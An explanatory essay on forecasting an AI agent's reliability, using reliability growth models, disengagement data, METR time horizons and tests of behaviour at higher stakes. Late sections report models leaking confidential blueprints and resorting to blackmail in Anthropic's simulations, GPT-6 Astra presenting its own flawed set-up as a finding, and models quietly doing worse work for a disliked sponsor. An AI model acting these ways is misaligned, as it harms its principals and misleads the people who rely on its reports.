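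*A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2013) used a larger collection of 50 data sets, 38 from published papers and 12 from open-source projects. The logarithmic model matched all 50 well when it was fitted to each whole data set. When it was fitted to the first two-thirds and used to forecast the final total, it came within 10% for only 18 of the 50. Those 18 included 17 of the 32 closed-source data sets and 1 of the 18 open-source ones. The Gompertz model, an S-shaped curve, did best on the open-source data, coming within 10% for 8 of the 18, but did so for only 5 of the other 32.

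A 10% error in the total is also a loose standard, because most of the failures have already happened. Suppose the second shop's agent fails 8 more times in the 50 days after day 100, which brings the total to 94. A forecast of no further failures would give a total of 86, which is close enough to be a good prediction by Ullah and colleagues' standard. By Keiller and Miller's measure, the same forecast would have a relative error of −100%.

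### Recalibration

If a model's errors are consistent, an analyst can correct for them. Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell set out a method for doing this in *Recalibrating software reliability models* (1990). Suppose the second shop finds that when its model gave a 30% chance of a failure within some period, failures actually came that soon half the time. The next time the model gives 30%, the shop reads it as 50%. The u-plot provides this conversion for every probability. If F(t) is the model's probability of a failure within time t, and G(x) is the share of past u values at or below x, the recalibrated probability is

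G(F(t))

In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Littlewood calls it "somewhat surprising" that a measure of past accuracy can also improve a model's forecasts.

Recalibration works only if the model's bias continues. If the errors vary from one forecast to the next with no consistent direction, recalibration has no bias to correct. Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, claims an improvement only in certain circumstances. Recalibration also needs a long series of forecasts. With 56 forecasts, the second shop's figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

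### Tandem's software releases

The most favourable evidence comes from Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed them to run without interruption. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) fitted the Goel-Okumoto model to the defects testers found in parts of four software releases and used it to forecast how many remained. Wood then compared the forecasts with the number of defects found in the first year of use. The counts are scaled so that the number testers found in release 1 equals 100.

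| Release | Found in testing | Forecast to remain | Found in the first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four forecasts were very close. Release 2 was a preliminary version that few customers used, and its testing overlapped with the testing of release 3, which added new features. Wood therefore treated the two as one release with new code added partway through, and this brought the forecast close to the actual figure.

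Wood tried nine models on release 1. At the end of testing, they forecast between 2 and 362 remaining defects; 34 appeared. The logarithmic model, which did best for Keiller and Miller and for Ullah and colleagues on closed-source data, forecast 60. The forecasts also depended on how Wood fitted the curve. For release 4, the Goel-Okumoto model forecast 10 remaining defects with least squares and 20 with maximum likelihood, which statisticians usually prefer for large samples. The 90% confidence interval for the maximum-likelihood forecast ran from 9 to 64.

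Wood preferred least squares partly because it agreed slightly better with field results, which were not available when testing ended. Wood does say that the changes for particular releases, such as combining releases 2 and 3, responded to differences already clear during testing. But no single procedure worked for all four releases, so a manager who had picked one in advance might have got much worse forecasts.

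The forecasts became stable only after about 60% of the testing period. In week 10 of 20, testers had found 75 defects in release 1, and the model forecast 23 more, but there turned out to be 59 more.

Tandem's results also support measuring time by use, as Musa proposed. When Wood measured release 4's testing in calendar weeks, the model gave no usable forecast until week 15, when it predicted 457 total defects. By week 19, the prediction had fallen to 85. With testing measured in processor time, the prediction moved only from 48 to 52 over the same weeks, and the actual total was 51.

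All these forecasts are counts of distinct defects, but an owner deciding whether to trust an agent with refunds needs the failure rate in use. Wood avoided forecasting that rate because it is hard to say how much customer use an hour of testing represents.

### From testing to use

The chapter on software in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) concludes that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development. The Council points out that the models leave out bad repairs, changing patterns of use, the environment in which people will use the software, and its interactions with hardware. Failures found by tests that were not comprehensive may be a poor guide to reliability, and many programs pass all their automated tests, which leaves no failures to fit a model to.

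This is compatible with Tandem's results because the Council was writing about systems still in development, whereas Wood's best forecasts came at the end of testing. Tandem also reused much of its test library from one release to the next. In the Tandem data, the defects that customers found tended to involve conditions that testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running continuously for months.

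The Council expects more from models based on measurements of the code, such as its complexity and how much of it programmers have recently changed. These measurements could help with an agent's conventional tools, but they have no obvious counterpart for a neural network's weights.

Growth models can also fail on data from real use if developers don't remove the faults. *A Case Study on the Applicability of Software Reliability Models* (Artail, Mrad and Mortada, 2007) examined billing software during its installation at a mobile phone operator. The developers used workarounds to make faults less frequent and left the proper repairs for a later patch. None of the models passed a test of fit on the unfiltered record of 39 failures. An agent's developers do something similar when they tell it to avoid a troublesome kind of request instead of correcting the cause.

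The second shop has an advantage over the defence contractors and Tandem because its 86 failures all occurred with real customers. A forecast for the same tasks doesn't have to extrapolate from testing to use. The shop loses this advantage if it widens the agent's scope. Shape of Code's 2025 review of the field concluded that no model for calculating software reliability yet improves on worst-case models, and that the problem may have no solution.

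### Waymo's disengagements

A self-driving car is more like an AI agent than billing software is, because the car relies on machine learning and its developers keep retraining it. When companies test these cars on public roads, a human driver usually supervises. California requires the companies to report every disengagement, which is a switch from autonomous driving to human control.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao and colleagues applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, covering 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, they used the models to forecast the median distance to the next one. The forecasts disagreed with one another, and u-plots showed that most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel-Okumoto was the most optimistic of the five models they plotted, while the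 logarithmic model had the least bias.

Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made the logarithmic model slightly too pessimistic. Four of the recalibrated models roughly agreed, and after the 400th disengagement they were more accurate than Goel-Okumoto, as measured by prequential likelihood. Their final estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

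Waymo's reports gave only monthly totals of disengagements and miles, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the analysis to see whether this affected the results. The study therefore mainly tests how well the models followed changes from month to month. California has published exact disengagement dates since December 2017, and *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used them for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public repository that includes two years of these records, which other researchers could use to repeat the forecasting test.

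### Why the trend does not support a safety claim

A company could use the Waymo forecasts to plan its road tests, but Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that it should not use them to decide whether a car is safe.

The number of disengagements depends on the human driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly because they distrust the car in unfamiliar traffic or find the ride uncomfortable. At other times, neither the car nor the driver recognises a danger, and they avoid an accident only by luck. The driver may also miss more of the car's mistakes as the car improves.

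The same thing could happen with an agent whose refunds a member of staff approves:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds the agent proposes | 10 | 5 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 60% |
| Corrections in the log | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong refunds that reach customers | 1 | 2 |

Corrections fall by two-thirds while the number of wrong refunds that reach customers doubles. A growth model fitted to the corrections could forecast them perfectly and still mislead the owner about safety. Zhao and colleagues add that judging cars by disengagements encourages companies to reduce the count instead of the danger.

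*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes the opposite view and treats the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. It uses the rate to plan tests that balance the risk of accepting an unreliable vehicle against the risk of rejecting a reliable one. The rate is a reasonable proxy for how often a supervised car will need its driver, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen without the driver.

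Zhao and colleagues' other reason is that a downward trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. The forecast that matters for safety is for the latest version, and the latest update may have made failures more frequent. The model can't reflect this until the next failure. Suppose the second shop's trend implies one serious failure in 1,000 days, and an update makes such failures ten times as frequent. An average of 100 days will pass before the next one. In the meantime the forecast won't get worse, and in Littlewood and Verrall's model it will improve. That failure will still be weak evidence of a change, because the old rate gave a 10% chance of a failure within 100 days.

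A good record of past forecasts doesn't remove this risk. Zhao and colleagues say that a trend could support a safety claim if there were a sound argument that every update makes the system more reliable, but nobody has found one yet, and it may be impossible. They suggest that it might help to restrict how the system learns and to test each new version in simulators and on a library of past failures before release.

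### Using a forecast as a prior belief

Zhao and colleagues see a legitimate use for growth models in safety assessment. A forecast can supply the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs, and the assessor can then update that belief with evidence about the current version.

Suppose the second shop's recalibrated model gives 90% confidence that the current version fails on no more than 0.3% of tasks, and the owner wants 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 1%. The shop needs about 106 tasks without a failure since the latest update, by the formula for a single setting. The 3/n rule, which uses no prior belief, would require 300. Neither count can include tasks the shop used to fit the growth model.

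Accidents are too rare to show a trend, so Zhao and colleagues suggest forecasting hazardous situations instead. Counting these means removing needless interventions from the log and adding dangers that nobody noticed at the time, which may require better monitoring. The second shop would therefore forecast wrong refunds, including those that a careful audit finds later, rather than complaints or corrections.

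The model also has to be well calibrated at the assessor's confidence level. If the prior is a 99% belief, about 99% of the forecasts the model made with 99% confidence should have come true, and researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high levels. By the 3/n rule, showing that no more than 1% of forecasts are wrong would take about 300 independent forecasts without a miss. The second shop has 56, which could support a 90% belief but not a 99% one. The check is also indirect, because the belief is about a failure rate and the shop can observe only the waits between failures.

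The shop's 90% confidence must also allow for the chance that the latest update made the agent worse. If it puts that chance at 5%, it could cautiously lower its confidence to 85%. It would then need about 172 tasks without a failure instead of 106.

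## Predicting success on longer or harder tasks

Reliability growth models predict an agent's future failures when its work stays the same. An owner may also want to predict how the agent will do on long tasks from its record on short ones, or on hard tasks from its record on easy ones. Suppose most tasks in the first shop's log would take a member of staff about five minutes, and the owner wants the agent to take on disputes that would take an hour. The owner needs to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and whether length is the right thing to measure.

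### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

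To estimate a horizon, METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls with task length. According to a LessWrong post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a β of about 0.81.

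Horizons have grown quickly since then. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for the 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

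The human times behind the longest horizons are uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend across models is therefore more certain than the horizon of any one model, but an owner would want to use the single-model horizon.

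METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. Like new hires, the people whose completion times serve as the human baseline had little background knowledge of each task. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

A long task in this sense is one that is hard to split up. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If a customer asks the shop's agent about 20 unrelated orders, the shop should treat the request as 20 short tasks. If the agent gets each one right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time.

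### The constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent still on track has the same chance of going wrong in each further minute of the task, measured in human time. One reason to expect this is that a long task has more steps, and each step could end the attempt. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by one half-life:

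success probability = 0.5^(t/h)

The half-life h is the same as the 50% horizon. For an agent with a half-life of four hours, the longest task it completes with 80% probability takes a person

240 × ln(1/0.8)/ln 2 = 77 minutes

Replacing 0.8 with 0.99 gives about 3.5 minutes, so an owner who wants 99% reliability from this agent would have to limit it to tasks about a seventieth as long as its horizon.

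METR's curve predicts lower success on short tasks than a constant hazard does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard makes them about three times shorter. With a constant hazard, GPT-5's half-life of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with 25 minutes on METR's curve. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a four-hour horizon, using GPT-5's β for METR's curve.

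| Human time for the task | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 91% |
| 77 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 24% |

On METR's curve, the 99% horizon would be under a minute. METR doesn't publish this figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

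### Recovery and differences between tasks

The constant hazard is plausible if every mistake is final, but agents can often recover. METR's 2025 paper compared transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. An agent that can undo a mistake fails only if the mistake is still there at the end. It has more time to fix an early mistake than a late one, so the risk of failure need not build up evenly over the task.

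Recovery depends on the agent noticing that something went wrong. METR's researchers also saw agents struggle in environments without clear feedback. Customer service can lack that feedback, since a customer who gets too large a refund probably won't report it.

Later analyses found that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. Ord concluded in 2026 that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and took this to mean that the hazard declines as a task goes on. But Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't infer a declining hazard from the curve of success against task length, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

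For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, it would complete only 20% of eight-hour tasks, the square of 45%. The hazard seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within every task, because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by four hours and almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones.

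METR's data suggest that an agent's reliability varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would succeed on only about one task in 64. A 50% success rate therefore describes the mix of tasks more than the agent's chances on any one of them. An owner who can tell which tasks the agent always completes could use it for those, even if its average success rate on tasks of that length is low.

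### Tasks twice as long as any in the record

If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally hard task twice as long. Four runs likewise stand in for a task four times as long, so repeated runs can be used to estimate success on tasks longer than any in the record. In an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which Ruiqi Zhao cites, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which four runs all succeeded half the time. Four successes in a row were therefore about as likely as one success on a task 2.3 times as long, not four times as long, so success fell faster with length than a constant hazard predicts.

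The first shop could run its 20 longest tasks four times each in a test environment. If 18 of them succeed in all four runs, the shop could expect roughly 90% success on tasks about twice as long. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 tasks, and it assumes that the shop's success rate changes with task length as it does on METR's software tasks.

Ruiqi Zhao also tested an assumption behind any such extrapolation, that the first half of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple sums using numbers from lists in its prompt. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second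 model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points between chains of 48 and 96 steps.

By the published figures, doubling the chain from 24 to 48 steps raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one wrong step from 13% to at least 78%. If the chance of failure at each step had stayed constant, that share would have risen to about 24%. Performance was much worse in the second half of the chain than in the first. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (pieces of text) for Qwen3-8B.

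These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a customer-service agent. But a dispute with twice as many messages gives the agent more text from the start, so the shop should test for the same problem. In the experiments, when the model received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. The shop could likewise divide a long dispute into stages, provided someone checks the result of each stage before the next begins.

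How much harder a task becomes when its length doubles also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI models to convert human time into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doubling task length from 10 minutes to 20 should reduce an agent's reliability less than doubling it from one hour to two.

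An extrapolation should start from the longest tasks in the record. Suppose 60 of the shop's 3,000 tasks would have taken staff about 20 minutes, and the new ones would take them 40. Sixty successes support an upper bound of 0.05 on the failure rate. With a constant hazard within each task, doubling the length would raise that bound to about 0.10. If failures rose sixfold, as they did in the arithmetic experiment, the bound would be 0.3. Using the 0.001 bound from all 3,000 tasks would mean judging 40-minute disputes mainly by five-minute look-ups.

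The second shop, whose agent has failed 86 times, can also fit a curve to its own log. If the agent fails on 0.6% of five-minute tasks and 1.1% of ten-minute tasks, METR's formula predicts about 2% for 20-minute tasks. The shop should fit the curve separately for each task class if it has enough failures. Otherwise, a change from look-ups to refunds could look like an effect of length.

### Predicting success from a task's features

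Length is a crude measure of difficulty. One dispute may take an hour because the customer sent 12 receipts, and another because it depends on an ambiguous clause in the returns policy. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues therefore rate tasks by what they require of the solver. Their collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), each question is rated on 18 scales of cognitive and knowledge demands. The ratings start at 0, for negligible demand, and the top category is for anything beyond level 5.

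The ratings make questions from unrelated benchmarks comparable. Zhou and colleagues use them, along with a rating of how hard an answer is to guess, to build an "assessor", a separate program that predicts whether a model will succeed on a new question. They report high predictive power both for new questions of familiar kinds and for tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor.

In a simplified version with one scale, suppose the shop's agent completes 98% of tasks at level 2 for reasoning and 90% at level 3. The odds of success fall from 49 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 5.4. If they fall by the same factor again, they will be 1.65 to 1 at level 4, a success rate of 62%. The predictions for levels 2 and 3 rest on data, but the one for level 4 depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. The new tasks should therefore fall within the range of the old ones on every scale that matters,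 and the assessor should flag any that don't.

High accuracy on new benchmarks is better evidence for this method than a close fit to old ones. But ADeLe's questions are text, and most of the shop's risks come from what the agent does with its tools. No general scale would reveal that the warranty database stores dates in an unusual order. An assessor can also rank tasks correctly by difficulty and still overestimate every probability. The shop would need to compare some predictions with actual results before relying on a figure such as 62%.

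### From familiar data to shifted data

An older way to predict performance in new conditions uses only accuracy scores. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues tested many image classifiers on pictures like those they were trained on and on pictures from a different source. When they plotted the two sets of scores against each other on suitable scales, the points lay close to a single line for many pairs of data sets. Classifiers usually lost accuracy on the new pictures, but those that did best on the familiar pictures also tended to do best on the new ones.

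Such a line can help predict another model's score. If three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data and 60%, 68% and 76% on shifted data, a fourth that scores 95% on familiar data should score about 84% on the shifted data. But drawing the line requires results from several models in the new conditions. The shop has one agent and no results on disputes, so it can't use the agent's score on familiar tasks to predict its score on disputes this way.

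The line doesn't always exist. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificially distorted pictures and for tissue images from different hospitals. Language models can depart from the line too. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within a point of each other on the yes/no reading questions described earlier, but were 29 points apart on the harder ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, summarises a model's benchmark results in one number, which can hide differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a team choosing a coding agent by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower in that field.

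### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch also tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Each score is the percentage of items on the grading list that the work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

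In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two had the highest scores on Epoch's index, but none of the six met the employee standard.

An average over so few tasks is imprecise. In October's round of 11, getting one task entirely right instead of entirely wrong would raise a model's average by about 9 points. Even so, the index alone would have shown an employer which models ranked highest, but not that their work still fell short of an employee's.

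In October the models also did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a pilot experiment, gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. More experiments of the same length would not help an agent that can't tell a flaw in its set-up from a result.

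Other comparisons show a similar gap between benchmarks and paid work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models that can complete week-long software tasks also designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 produced work that a client would accept on 15.8% of the projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

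Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may arise because Naam infers the METR horizons from index scores and the companies define success in their own ways. The gap is still a reason not to use a published horizon to forecast performance on work that METR didn't test.

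### Tasks of another kind

The shop has less evidence about new kinds of tasks than about longer versions of old ones. An agent that handles disputes badly could have the same record there as one that handles them well, and neither a time horizon nor an index score was measured on the shop's customers. Predictions from task features are most useful when the new tasks combine familiar demands and have checkable results, and least useful when success depends on judgement, such as deciding whether an angry customer has a fair complaint.

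The shop can use the ratings to decide what to test first. It could pick 20 old disputes, including the most demanding ones, run the agent on them, and have staff grade the results as they would a colleague's work. Suppose 13 of the 20 are acceptable. If the 20 were a random sample, the success rate would be between about 41% and 85%. The range is wide, and a sample weighted towards hard disputes would probably understate the rate, but the result is enough to show that someone needs to review the agent's decisions on disputes like these.

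## Judging a record when the stakes rise

A task can become riskier to delegate without becoming longer or harder. Suppose the shop starts selling commercial kitchen equipment, so a single refund can be $50,000 instead of $50. The steps are the same, but each mistake costs more. Larger sums also attract fraud and closer review, and the agent may act differently when it sees the amount. These changes need separate estimates because some can raise the risk while others lower it.

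### What the same failure rate costs

The expected loss per task is the failure probability multiplied by the cost of a failure. If the agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong and each mistake costs $50, the expected loss is

0.001 × $50 = $0.05

If a mistake costs $50,000, the failure probability has to fall to one in a million to keep the expected loss at five cents per task. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 3 million tasks without a failure. Those tasks would have to be $50,000 refunds, or tasks that the shop can show are just as hard.

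Equal expected loss is a strict standard, and the owner could reasonably choose another. Suppose the agent saves $5 of staff time on each refund, staff get one refund in 2,000 wrong, and the shop makes 100 of these large refunds a year.

| Standard for $50,000 refunds | Highest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same expected loss per task as at $50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
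| At most a 1-in-1,000 chance of any failure in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected loss no greater than the staff time saved | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| No more expensive overall than using staff | 6 in 10,000 | 5,000 |

The last row is the most lenient because it allows for the mistakes staff would have made: 1/2,000 + 5/50,000 = 0.0006. It makes sense if staff would otherwise do the work, but the shop would have to measure their failure rate as carefully as the agent's. If one $50,000 loss would close the shop, the second row is more relevant, since an average treats one ruinous loss like 1,000 small ones.

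The average loss in a log can also leave out rare, severe failures. Suppose a busier shop's log shows 30 mistakes of $50 each in 30,000 tasks, an average loss of five cents per task. If the agent also makes one $50,000 mistake per million tasks on average, its expected loss is ten cents per task. The log has a 97% chance of containing no such mistake, so the owner would probably see only half of the expected loss.

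When classes of task differ in cost, the weighted sum for the failure probability needs one more factor:

expected loss per task = p₁q₁L₁ + p₂q₂L₂ + … + pₘqₘLₘ

Here Lᵢ is the cost of a failure in class i. Suppose a wrong large refund costs the first shop $2,000 and no other mistake costs more than $50. The agent's clean record of 3,000 tasks includes only six large refunds, so in the worst case consistent with that record, it gets 39% of large refunds wrong. The upper bound on expected loss is then $1.57 per task under the old mix and $80 if large refunds rise to 10.2% of tasks.

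Limiting the damage from a mistake is often easier than proving that mistakes are rare. If the shop holds large payments for a day and stops nine in ten of the wrong ones before they go out, the expected loss falls tenfold even if the agent is no more reliable.

### How fraudsters and reviewers respond

People have more reason to attempt fraud when the refund is larger. Suppose a false claim takes $20 worth of effort and a shop's refund agent pays one in 100. An attempt earns 50 cents on average when refunds are $50, so few people would bother, but it earns $50 when refunds are $5,000. The agent has the same weakness at both amounts, but nobody has much reason to exploit it when refunds are small, so the shop can learn little about it from a clean record of small refunds.

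Fraud also makes failures correlated. Someone who finds wording that gets a false claim paid will use it again, and may share it. An agent that pays 1% of false claims when their wording varies could pay most of them once they all use the wording that worked.

How much fraud a higher refund limit would bring is uncertain, and the evidence from experiments is indirect. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 models in simulations. In one, the model worked for a military contractor and received an email asking for confidential blueprints. The sender claimed to represent a rival company, but the model had no specific evidence of this. Every model sent the blueprints in some runs, at rates from 4% to 100%, and Anthropic concluded that models are susceptible to scams and phishing. However, the researchers had given the models a goal that leaking the blueprints would serve. Without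 such a goal or a threat to the model, leaks almost never happened, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would fall for ordinary refund fraud.

Larger sums also bring more review. Staff may review every payment above a threshold, and a customer who is owed $5,000 will complain if it doesn't arrive. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests for a $50 refund are false, the agent approves two of them, and nobody checks. Among 1,000 requests for a $5,000 refund, 50 are false and the agent approves ten, but a reviewer stops nine. Wrong payments fall from two to one even though the agent makes five times as many mistakes, but the loss rises from $100 to $5,000.

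*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes a participant in Anthropic's study who said blackmail had appeared in simulations but not in real use because agents in real use had limited permissions and needed human approval to act. Raising the stakes often means relaxing some of those limits.

### Agents' choices when the amount changes

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's willingness to take risks changes with the sum at stake. They offered each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds of paying 50% or 150% of its average value, so a gamble worth $1,000 on average paid either $500 or $1,500. They varied the sure amount in 41 steps, offered each choice 50 times, and found the sure amount at which the model was indifferent. They repeated this for gambles worth from $10 to $10 million on average.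 The table shows how far below the gamble's average value that sure amount was.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would accept a guaranteed $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average value across the range. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a fund manager who tries a model on a small sum before handing over the whole portfolio, then finds it more cautious than the trial suggested.

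Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly identical answers when the researchers reworded a small gamble or reordered its options, but their choices changed with the amount at stake. An agent that handles every variation of a $50 request the same way could therefore treat a $50,000 request differently.

All these payoffs were hypothetical, and the researchers say that choices between gambles may not predict what an agent does in its work. If the same caution appeared in customer service, it would help against fraud but might lead the agent to refuse refunds that customers are owed.

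Other experiments found less orderly changes. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play 10,000 games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This keeps the penalties' relative sizes the same, so it shouldn't affect a player who cares only about the penalties. But Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied only between 37% and 45%.

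Some instructions had opposite effects at different scales. Telling Haiku 4.5 that it was cooperative, rather than selfish, raised its cooperation by 21 percentage points at most scales but lowered it by 22 points at the two smallest. Behaviour generally changed most at the low end, where the penalties were small fractions, so the models may have been reacting partly to how the numbers looked. Han and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models between ordinary and very large penalties. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that an instruction it tested on $50 refunds will have the same effect on $50,000 ones.

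A higher limit can cause more damage even if the agent's judgement stays the same. In an investment game in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), raising the permitted bet from $10 to $70 increased the share of games that ended in bankruptcy from 5.8% to 46.5%, averaged over six models. Part of the increase is probably arithmetic, since it takes fewer losing bets of $70 than of $10 to use up the same money.

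How a model responds to higher stakes can also depend on whether the harm or the benefit grows. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models a choice between a harmful option with a business benefit and a safer one. All the models avoided the harmful option more often when it affected more people. When the benefit grew from 10% to 50%, cautious models such as GPT-5 hardly changed their choices, but some others chose the harmful option more often.

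A change in behaviour can also be hard to spot. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers told models that good work would fund a harmful cause. After removing outright refusals, they compared the results with work on the same tasks without a sponsor. Judges preferred the work for the harmful cause only 40.5% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if quality were equal. For grant abstracts, the figure was 29.9%. A log that records only whether the agent finished the task would not show this drop in quality.

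In these results, some models become more cautious as stakes rise, others take more risk for a larger gain, and the same model may do either depending on the situation. The shop's owner therefore can't use the results to adjust an old failure rate, and has to test the shop's own agent at the new amounts.

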